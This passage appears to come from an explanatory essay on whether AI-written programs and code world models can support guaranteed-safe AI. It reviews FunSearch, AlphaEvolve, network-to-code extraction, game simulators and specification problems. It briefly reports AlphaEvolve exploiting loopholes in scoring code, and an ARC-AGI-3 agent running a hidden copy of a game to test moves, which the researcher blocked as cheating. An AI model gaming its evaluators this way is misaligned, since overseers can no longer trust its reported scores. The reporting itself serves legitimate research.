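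### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find programs

In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, a language model writes programs and ordinary software tests them. One of the problems it worked on was finding large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edge of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

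The search works as follows:

1. People write an evaluator and the outline of a program. For cap sets, the outline goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The function that sets the priorities starts by giving every point the same value.
2. The software picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring versions with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
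3. A language model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs the program and counts the points in its cap set. It discards any program that crashes, takes too long or breaks the rules.
5. The software stores the new function with its score and returns to step 2.

The software evolves several populations of programs separately. It periodically replaces the worst populations with copies of good programs from the others, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one mediocre idea.

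FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A short program can confirm the result by testing the points. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs found the set. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same loop with stronger language models. FunSearch evolves one short function, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files in several programming languages and optimise several scores at once. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching or beating the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and setting new records on about 20 per cent.

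AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ for 4×4 matrices. The improvement from 49 to 48 compounds for larger matrices, because they can be split into blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using the new method at five levels takes about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

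This kind of search has since become much cheaper, at least for some problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for $28 in its title. Its system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per iteration and keeps no evolutionary database. In its own reported results, the open-source system CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, another open-source system, to search for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

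All these systems make discoveries through general methods that use computation, as Sutton recommends, and they produce source code. The readability claim therefore holds for at least some problems.

### Whether people can learn from the programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes how Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues learned from some of the code FunSearch found. While working on a related problem that yields cap sets in higher dimensions, they noticed that one evolved function treated the coordinates in groups of three, and that the solution stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry, which raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The increase is small, but the researchers could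 make it only because they could read the program, since they would not have seen the symmetry in a list of points or a network's weights.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. Suppose the job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing power and a fraction $m$ of its free memory. The evolved program gives the machine the score

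$$-\left(c + m + \frac{c}{m} + \frac{m}{c}\right)$$

and favours machines with high scores. A machine on which the job would take 20 per cent of each resource scores −2.4. If the job would take 10 per cent of the processing power and 40 per cent of the memory, the score falls to −4.75. An engineer can see the reason for this, because a machine that runs out of memory can't use its remaining processing power.

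Alexander Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that this function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network for the job, because the code performed better and engineers could interpret and debug it. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI need cases like this, in which AI writes a program that people can read and that outperforms the learned alternative. This function is also easier to understand because it depends on only two quantities.

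The matrix method is much harder to learn from. Each of its 48 multiplications combines entries of the two input matrices and contributes to entries of the answer, so describing the whole method takes $48 \times (16+16+16) = 2{,}304$ coefficients. A computer can verify the method almost instantly by checking 4,096 equations, but someone who reads all the coefficients may still not understand why 48 multiplications are enough.

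Longer programs will probably make this worse. FunSearch evolved functions of about ten to twenty lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of hundreds of lines. *SeaEvo* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is to evolve strategies in natural language alongside the programs. The strategies are meant to improve the search, and do in most settings, but they might also help a reader understand the programs. An auditor would still have to check that a program follows its stated strategy.

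### The search needs an automatic score

All these systems need an evaluator that can score thousands or millions of programs without human help. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) says that algorithm discovery typically assumes a well-defined evaluator that a computer can run. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that the user must supply the evaluator, and that the evaluator keeps the language model's errors from derailing the search.

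The score also has to be hard to cheat. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It sometimes exploited loopholes in their scoring code instead of solving the problem. They could tighten the code and try again because they knew what conditions a real solution had to satisfy.

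Scoring a program is harder when it controls a warehouse robot, because the evaluator has to determine whether the robot would hit anyone. Testing thousands of bad controllers around real people would be too dangerous, so the evaluator needs a simulator, which is itself a world model. If the simulated workers never step backwards, the search may find a controller that is unsafe around people who do. More computation would make this worse, because a longer search has more chances to find such flaws in the simulator.

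People could also evolve the world model and score it by how well it predicts recorded data. But as with Bayesian inference, a hazard that never appears in the data can't affect the result.

### Extracting code from trained networks

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes that developers use neural networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, extract these as formally verified software, and deploy the software in place of the networks. He points out that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know as code, while cats can't write down any. He conjectures that the fraction a network can export as code grows with its intelligence.

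Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested extraction on a small scale with MIPS, the tool that produced the verified addition program. They trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state, on 62 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes. MIPS simplified the network's weights and looked for patterns in its internal states. On binary addition, for example, the states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry digit. Once MIPS had translated the states into bits or whole numbers, it tabulated how each state led to the next and searched for a short formula that reproduced the table.

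MIPS produced a correct Python program for 32 of the 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of inputs and outputs but not the networks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so together they solved 43. The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 52 per cent measures only how often MIPS could extract a correct program from a perfectly trained network.

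MIPS couldn't extract a program from a network that kept track of whether 0 or 1 had appeared more often, because the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of distinct states. On another task, it failed because noise put wrong numbers in a few entries of the table. GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for both tasks. Short programs existed, but MIPS couldn't derive them from networks that had learned to do the same job.

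Even successful extraction can produce code that is hard to understand. One network learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the extracted program starts with 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with formulas such as $-b+c+190$. With simplification, it stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are explicit and give the same answers, so a verifier could approve either. But an auditor could understand the simplified program in seconds, while the other might take an hour to work out by hand.

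More recently, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied much larger networks in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They focused on attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which words it draws on as it processes each word. They recorded each head's attention pattern on simple stories and had another language model write a Python function to predict the pattern from the text. After scoring each function by how much its prediction overlapped with the real pattern, they asked for one revision. This produced a library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models with up to three billion parameters, for about $150.

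The researchers then replaced real attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the closest matches. Replacing a quarter of the attention heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. Performance on question-answering tests didn't fall significantly until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

These figures make the programs seem more complete than they are. Many of the closest matches are heads that mostly attend to the first word and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. The programs also predict only where a head attends, while the network's weights still determine what information it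 passes on.

The study provides weak support for Tegmark's conjecture. Hayes and colleagues report that the average overlap rose from 69 per cent in GPT-2 to 79 per cent in Llama-3B, the largest model. In their appendix, however, they give 61 per cent for GPT-2 and describe the matches in Llama-3B as generally moderate. Tegmark also expects more intelligent networks to export their own knowledge, but in this study a separate language model produced the explanations.

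### What the 96 per cent measures

Tegmark's talk includes a more impressive figure, a 96 per cent success rate. He applies it to using AI to help prove that existing code meets its specification, which is an easier task than extracting verified code from networks. The summary above the transcript puts the figure in the same sentence as his extraction proposal, so readers could easily assume that researchers had achieved that rate for extraction.

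The figure comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which used DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs. Each program already has code and a specification but lacks the hints that Dafny's built-in verifier needs, and the language model has to supply them. In an example from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, and its specification requires the result to be $n(n+1)/2$. The verifier can complete the proof if the program includes the hint that the running total after $i$ steps is $i(i+1)/2$.

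For about 96 per cent of the programs, at least one of seven language models succeeded. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on 89 per cent. That is the figure to compare with the earlier 68 per cent, from June 2024, which also came from a single model. The improvement is still large, with about two thirds fewer failures. But none of the work involved extracting knowledge from a trained network.

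Bursuc and colleagues also tested the harder task of writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification. They again counted a task as solved if any model solved it:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Most of these tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code. The results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would only show that AI can write verified code when given a formal specification. Tegmark's proposal also requires someone to specify what a network has learned, and nobody has such a specification for most of what large networks have learned.

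### Where networks still win

Explicit programs still perform far worse than trained neural networks at tasks such as recognising objects in images. In an online debate about hand-coded AI, one former robotics developer challenged others to write a function that takes a photograph as a grid of pixel colours and counts the palm trees. He expected any function that did this well to be a giant, inscrutable collection of numbers, even if a superintelligent programmer wrote it. Another participant replied that explicit rules can do better when data are scarce, and gave the example that Newton's laws would predict the positions of the planets much better than a network trained on 10,000 examples.

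The extraction results fit both views. MIPS recovered simple versions of Newton's laws for a moving body, gravity and a spring, which GPT-4 Turbo failed to find from examples. But nobody has extracted a readable program that matches a large language model, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve still need such models to write their programs.

A warehouse robot needs both kinds of program. A short formula gives its stopping distance, but detecting a person in a camera image is more like counting palm trees. In the warehouse model by Proma and colleagues, a neural network would probably have to detect people. Even if the rest of the model were exact, a proof that the robot brakes for every person it detects wouldn't protect someone the network missed.

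## How well AI-written world models predict

A code world model is a program, usually written by a language model, that takes an environment's state and an action and returns the next state. The defenders' reply to the bitter lesson depends on whether AI can write accurate code world models for the settings where people want safety guarantees. So far, researchers have tested such models mostly in games.

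### How a language model writes a simulator

Several later systems build on WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (2024). One of their test games was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The system works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first at random, and records each action with the state before it, the state after it and the reward.
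2. A language model reads some of these records and writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward.
3. Ordinary software runs the program on every recorded step and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. If any prediction is wrong, the language model receives the failed cases and revises the program. The software chooses which draft to revise, usually one that already explains many records.
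5. Once the program reproduces every record, a planner uses it to search for actions that lead to a reward, and the agent carries them out. If the game does something unexpected, the loop returns to step 2.

Step 3 tests only whether the program explains past observations. The new actions in step 5 are a harder test, as are records that researchers withhold from the language model.

In Sokoban, the agent built a working model from its first 50 actions, for about $15 in language model fees. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn the game with two boxes. But Sokoban dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues think the language model's existing knowledge of the game was almost surely an important reason the agent learned so fast. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since a language model that chose its own moves solved only about 15 per cent of basic levels.

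The agent could also reuse its programs. In a series of grid games, it extended its old program when keys and doors appeared for the first time. When only the goal changed, it could follow the new instruction without further experience of the environment.

Several programs usually fit the same few records, and WorldCoder favors one in which the agent can reach its goal. If the agent has never touched a key, for example, the program may predict a reward for touching it, so the agent tries it and finds out. This optimism speeds up exploration in games, where a failed attempt does little harm. A safety model should be pessimistic instead. If a robot has never driven through the gap between two shelves, its records may fit both a program in which it gets through and one in which it knocks a shelf over. The verifier then has to allow for the shelf falling.

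When people have already written down the rules, the language model can start from those. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a Google DeepMind system that translates a game's rules from English into a Python program, which game-playing software uses to search for good moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues (2025) tested the system on ten games, including four invented for the study. The system did as well as or better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games when Gemini chose its own moves.

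*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also starts from stated rules and uses no training data. Its software accepts a program only if the program runs without breaking declared conditions, which for a board game might include that two pieces never occupy the same square. The paper claims that accepted programs stay exact however long the simulation runs. A program that implements the rules correctly does have this advantage over a neural network, whose small errors can build up. But it is exact only relative to the stated rules, and nobody has such rules for how pedestrians behave.

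### Hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, dropped this assumption and moved on to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of one large program, a language model writes hundreds of small ones, each for a single regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

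$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Fitting the weights to recorded play reduces the influence of bad programs, and the system deletes those with very low weights.

Suppose a character's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One program, with a weight of 1, gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another, with a weight of 0.5, gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight, then multiplying the two results for each speed, gives about 0.253, 0.089 and 0.032. Dividing each by their sum gives 68, 24 and 8 per cent, so the combined prediction is closer to that of the more heavily weighted program.

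In Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, the agent that planned with PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average. WorldCoder lost by 17. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to act without a world model, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps of practice. But with more practice, PPO followed the pattern Sutton describes, overtaking PoE-World after more than a million steps and winning by 17 points after 20 million.

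Montezuma's Revenge produced the opposite result. The player has to use ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. PPO never reached the key in 20 million steps, while the PoE-World agent did so after watching less than a minute of play and practising for at most 3,000 steps. It also succeeded in a rearranged version with more enemies and ladders, without having seen a demonstration of that version. But PPO is a weak baseline for this game, which rewards exploration, because other learning algorithms explore much better.

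PoE-World's predictions were still poor. On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, it got everything in the next frame right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. For individual attributes of moving objects, such as their speed, it was right 76 per cent of the time and WorldCoder 58 per cent. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines, divided among hundreds of small programs. An auditor could read each one in a minute, but would also have to work out what they predict together.

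Both systems needed other software to turn the screen into a list of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust that software by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

In *One Life to Learn*, Zaid Khan and colleagues (2025) tested an even harder setting, in which an agent has only one life to explore a survival game with random events and no guidance. Each rule in their system, OneLife, has a condition and an effect, and only rules whose conditions hold contribute to a prediction. OneLife did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

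### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a written model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. The main score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people took on their first attempt. People can solve all the games, but frontier AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python simulator of each game, check the simulator against everything the agent had seen, and plan with it. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 41 per cent with the language model GPT-5.4 and 58 per cent with GPT-5.5. These scores don't show that the simulator was responsible, since a good coding agent might do as well without one.

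Rodionov therefore ran a controlled comparison, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). He tested four versions of a simpler agent. One had to keep only a description of the game in English. Another also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. A third received repeated prompts to simplify its program. The fourth received the same prompts, along with templates and checking tools, and had to make its program reproduce every recorded screen exactly. Average scores, in per cent, were:

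| Language model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

In three of the four settings, the agent did better with only a description than with an unchecked program. The version with a checked program always did best, sometimes narrowly, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the description-only version. The choice of language model and the amount of reasoning usually mattered more than the form of the world model. The average across the four versions rises from 34 per cent in the top row to 73 per cent in the bottom row.

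Rodionov later repeated part of the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, both the description-only version and the checked version completed all 183 levels. The description-only version scored 96 per cent and took 10,111 actions, while the checked version scored 99 per cent and took 7,758. People took 17,135 actions. So a capable enough agent could play these games well without an explicit world model, although having one made it more efficient.

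The results have some limits. The description-only agent could run code and sometimes wrote short scripts, so the experiment tests the value of maintaining a simulator, not the value of code in general. Each version played each game only once. The games were public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the models may have seen material about them in training. A program that passes every check can still mislead the agent. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a technical failure, an agent with the checking tools used 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61.

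A verifier can't prove anything about a few paragraphs of English, so developers who want a safety guarantee need the program even if the agent plays almost as well with only a description. Here the explicit model improved the scores but required more computation. Needing more computation is a much smaller problem for guaranteed-safe AI than losing performance would be, since Sutton expects computation to keep getting cheaper.

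*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines English notes, a Python program and a record of how uncertain the agent is about each kind of object. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system scored 78.4 per cent on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. The paper gives 1.5 per cent as the score of Claude Opus 4.8 alone, but the system adds much more than a program. Without the record of uncertainty, it scored 58.2 per cent, mostly because it kept repeating familiar actions and never discovered some of the rules. It also learned faster with the English notes, which preserved hypotheses that weren't ready to be written as code.

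One experiment bears on whether readability holds a model back. Several versions of the system received the same recorded play, with different limits on how each could organise its code. The version that had to put each object's behaviour in that object's own part of the program made the worst predictions of unseen events, despite using more tokens on average. Many programmers would choose this tidy structure, but in these games one event often changes several objects at once. The version with the best predictions kept a separate record of each object but could work out their interactions together. Its code was still explicit, so the worse predictions came from requiring a particular human way of organising code, much as Sutton would expect.

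### Compared with neural world models

AI-written code has done best when data about a new environment are scarce and the environment provides a neat list of objects. WorldCoder and PoE-World both learned from far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning and could reuse what they had learned in a changed environment. When data were plentiful, as in Pong after 20 million steps, a neural network did much better than the code.

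None of these studies gave a code world model and a neural one the same data and counted the mistakes of each, so they provide little evidence about which has the lower prediction error. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World's predictions with those of WorldCoder, another code world model. They could not have included PPO in that comparison, because it does not predict future states. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments compared programs with English descriptions, not with neural world models.

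Piriyakulkij and colleagues give anecdotal evidence that Diamond, a neural world model, sometimes predicted that a player could walk through a wall or teleport, even after training on almost 100 hours of play. WorldCoder's program let the player fly, so writing the model as code doesn't prevent such mistakes. But it does make them easier to find and correct, because someone can look for the missing rule.

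A fair comparison would also have to separate perception errors from prediction errors. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) does this by testing programs once with objects' true positions and once with positions estimated from images. If a program predicts well only with the true positions, the software that estimates positions needs improvement, and the program's laws of motion may be correct.

Another option is to use both kinds of model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps track of a virtual world in code, and a neural network renders that world as realistic video. People can read the world's rules, while the network handles its appearance, which nobody could write good rules for. A robot has to do the reverse and work out an explicit state from images.

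### Small errors over many steps

A model that is almost always right can still be wrong at some point in a long run. If the chance of an error at each step is at most $\epsilon$, whatever has happened before, the model is right for $n$ steps in a row with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of staying safe in the real world is 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, because many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after the first error.

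The bound is very demanding for a real robot. If a warehouse robot chooses a command ten times a second, it takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. To keep the chance of a model error below one in a million per shift, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$. Nobody could confirm an error rate that low by testing. If a model makes no errors in $N$ representative trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about $3/N$. The test would need about 860 billion steps without an error, which would take one robot about 2,700 years running continuously.

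Average accuracy is also a poor guide to $\epsilon$, because a planner doesn't choose actions at random. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 blocked routes, and the model wrongly marks each one as clear with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks clear is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. If that route is also the shortest, the planner will choose it. A model that is wrong about one route in a thousand could then be wrong about most of the routes the robot takes.

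### Safe predictions can be inaccurate

Since testing can't establish such low error rates, they have to come from something else, such as physical limits. A safety guarantee can use these limits because its model has to be sound, not exact. In formal terms, the model has to over-approximate what can happen. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, let $R(s,a)$ be the set of outcomes that can really follow and $M(s,a)$ the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

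$$R(s,a) \subseteq M(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A world model is sound if the set of outcomes it predicts at each step always includes what actually happens. Every real sequence of events is then one that the model allows, so a policy that is safe in all the sequences the model allows is safe in reality. The sets need to describe only the variables in the specification, such as the distance between a robot and a person. A model that predicts exactly where a person will step is unsound even if it is right 99 per cent of the time.

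The cost of soundness is lost usefulness. Take the warehouse robot that needs half a second and half a metre to stop. If the model allows for faster people, it will be wrong less often, but the robot will also have to brake earlier. The frequencies in this table are invented to illustrate the trade-off:

| Fastest person the model allows for | Chance that the next person is faster | Distance at which the robot must brake | Lower bound on safety over 1,000 encounters |
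|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres per second | 1 in 100 | 1.25 metres | 0.00004 |
| 2 metres per second | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 metres | 0.368 |
| 3 metres per second | 1 in 10,000 | 2 metres | 0.905 |
| 6 metres per second | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 metres | 0.999 |

Only the last row comes close to an acceptable guarantee, but under it the robot could never pass anyone in an aisle 3 metres wide. Better knowledge could improve the trade-off. For example, if the robot could reliably detect that someone was pushing a heavy trolley, the model could use a lower speed limit for that person.

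The sets also grow with time. If we know only that a person moves at no more than 2 metres per second, they could be anywhere in an area of about 13 square metres after one second, and about 1,260 square metres after ten. A robot that had to prove a ten-second trip safe before setting off would need an almost empty warehouse.

PoE-World involved a similar trade-off in Montezuma's Revenge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say their model tends to over-approximate the possible futures because Atari games are too complex to simulate perfectly. Its small programs also include some noise, so no outcome has a probability of zero. Treated as a set of possible outcomes, the model's predictions would be sound but would exclude nothing. The researchers therefore added learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. The share of next frames that the model predicted correctly hardly changed,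 from 30 to 31 per cent, but the planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts instead of 2. In the rearranged game, it succeeded in 4 of 9 instead of 2, with no change in accuracy. Nine attempts are too few to establish the size of the effect, but a model can evidently become more useful without predicting the next frame better. However, a constraint learned from data may rule out something that can happen, and a proof that relies on it would then be worthless.

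A model can also predict everything needed for a task and still leave out what matters for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two situations may lead to the same reward but differ in whether an action is safe. For example, a delivery robot that learns only to predict delivery times may not distinguish a child in the aisle from a box, because driving around either takes equally long.

### Software, machines and people

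Explicit models have the clearest advantage in software. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, explains that programs behave much like deterministic machines that move from one state to another, and that they often report their own failures. Sometimes nobody has to write a model, because a copy of the program can serve as one. One of Rodionov's agents seems to have discovered this in an early test, when it started a second copy of the game where it could try moves without affecting its score. Rodionov treated this as cheating and blocked it, but a verifier could legitimately use a copy to test a firewall. The open web is less predictable because other people keep changing it. For the web, the survey describes a simulator trained on more than a million recorded sequences of actions.

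In physical systems, engineers often know the form of a law but not its exact numbers. If friction limits how hard a robot can brake on a level floor, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.5 metres if $\mu$ is 0.4, and about 1 metre if a wet floor reduces $\mu$ to 0.2. A sound model doesn't have to predict the friction at each spot, only use a value that is low enough for all of them. A language model could easily write this program. Finding out how slippery the floor gets takes measurements.

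There is little direct evidence that code world models work in noisy physical settings. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that WorldCoder needs discrete, symbolic states, while the real world is "messy and continuous". Courtis and colleagues say their system would need significant extensions to handle random or continuous environments. Neural world models are further along. Researchers have already used them to train physical robots and to predict which parts of the space around a car will be occupied.

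*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes combining the strengths of both. A neural network would learn to group the robot's observations into a limited number of symbolic states, such as "corridor clear" or "worker nearby". The agent would also learn how likely each state is to follow another, and a verifier would check the resulting model against a specification. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write new models as programs for the verifier to check.

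The proposal depends on measuring how far the symbolic model departs from reality. Suppose the model gives the corridor a 97 per cent chance of staying clear at each step, and the real chance is 95 per cent, an error of 0.02. If no other transition has a larger error, the model's estimate of the risk over ten steps is wrong by at most $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 0.18. A verifier could add 0.18 to its risk estimate to allow for this, but that margin alone would be larger than any risk a warehouse would accept.

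The error can also be much larger in places the robot rarely visits. In the paper's example, a delivery robot that has learned its way around the main corridor finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. According to the paper, current estimates of such errors are conservative and often assume that the robot has already explored everywhere. It is not yet known whether the error margins can shrink enough to be useful.

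Human and social behaviour is the hardest case. *AI and World Models* argues that a world model that covers only physics can't act as a guardrail for a general AI system, because the system's outputs can also do harm through what people believe and decide. The model would have to cover the social world and what people think, and be written in symbolic form or as ordinary software, because nobody can prove general statements about billions of network weights. The paper explains that simple restrictions are valuable in engineering because they reduce what a safety case has to consider. A steam locomotive runs on rails, so its safety case can leave out fields and beaches, but few facts about people rule out as much.

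None of the experiments described here tested a code world model of human behaviour, so they don't show how one compares with a neural network in the domain where critics most expect explicit models to fail. Human behaviour is also hard to predict because people respond to the system itself. If workers learn that a robot always stops for them, they may start stepping in front of it, and predictions based on data from before the robot arrived will underestimate how often this happens. A limit on how fast people can move would still hold after this change in behaviour.

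## What people must specify, and whether they can check what AI drafts

In all of Sutton's examples, people supplied the objective. A chess program has to reach checkmate, and a Go program has to finish with more territory than its opponent. Speech recognition researchers scored systems by the share of words the systems got wrong. Learning and search replaced human ideas about how to reach these goals, but even AlphaZero relied on people to define winning. The bitter lesson is therefore not a reason to reject a safety specification just because people wrote it.

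Some safety specifications contain more than a goal. "The robot never touches a person" is a goal, like checkmate. "The robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres" is advice about how to reach that goal, like Deep Blue's rule about blocked rooks. Engineers may prefer the braking rule because it is easier to verify. But a learned controller might find a way to pass people safely at one metre, and the rule would forbid it. Sutton's argument applies much more to rules like this than to the goal itself.

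Even a simple objective can miss something people care about. The standard score in speech recognition is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "the robot must not move". A system that drops "the" has an error rate of 20 per cent, and so does a system that drops "not". Speech researchers could live with this, because most errors in a long transcript matter about equally. A safety specification can't afford to treat a harmless mistake and a dangerous one alike.

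### Learning the goal from behaviour

If people find it hard to state what they want, AI might learn it from them. In reward learning, an algorithm uses people's behavior, or their choices between two outcomes, to infer a reward function that scores outcomes by how much people want them.

The difficulty is that several reward functions usually fit the same data. Suppose an algorithm watches a driver who always stops at red lights. The driver may want to avoid collisions, or may only want to avoid fines. Call these goals $R_c$ and $R_f$, and the observations $D$. By Bayes' rule,

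$$\frac{P(R_c \mid D)}{P(R_f \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_c)}{P(D \mid R_f)} \times \frac{P(R_c)}{P(R_f)}.$$

If every junction in the data has a camera, a driver with either goal would stop, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The algorithm therefore keeps its initial preference between the two goals, and more stops wouldn't change it. But the goals differ at junctions without cameras, where a car that had learned to avoid fines might drive through a red light.

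A single observation at a junction without a camera would be more informative than the million. If a driver who cares only about fines would stop there one time in ten, while a driver who fears collisions always would, one stop multiplies the odds in favour of $R_c$ by ten. Observing different situations therefore helps more than observing the same one repeatedly. But many of the situations that would distinguish two safety goals have never been recorded, and nobody would want to stage them.

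Even perfect data would leave some ambiguity. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Algorithms need further assumptions to rule out such rewards, including some about how skilled people are. If a driver often brakes late, an algorithm that assumes skilled driving will infer a reward that doesn't penalise near misses. The learned reward is also usually a neural network, so guaranteed-safe AI that used it would have a specification nobody can read.

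In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the problem goes beyond reward learning, because it is practically impossible to capture a developer's intentions in any formal objective. A system that optimises an imperfect objective hard enough may start to work against those intentions. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation it would take for this to happen, Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

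This argument is stronger against objectives that a system maximises than against safety specifications. A guaranteed-safe system has to keep a risk below a limit and gains nothing by reducing the measured risk further. But the robot also has a job to do, such as delivering parts quickly, and the fastest routes may be the ones that exploit gaps in the specification. If the specification forbids touching people but not frightening them, a robot that optimises for speed may learn to drive at people to make them jump aside.

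### Rewards from experience

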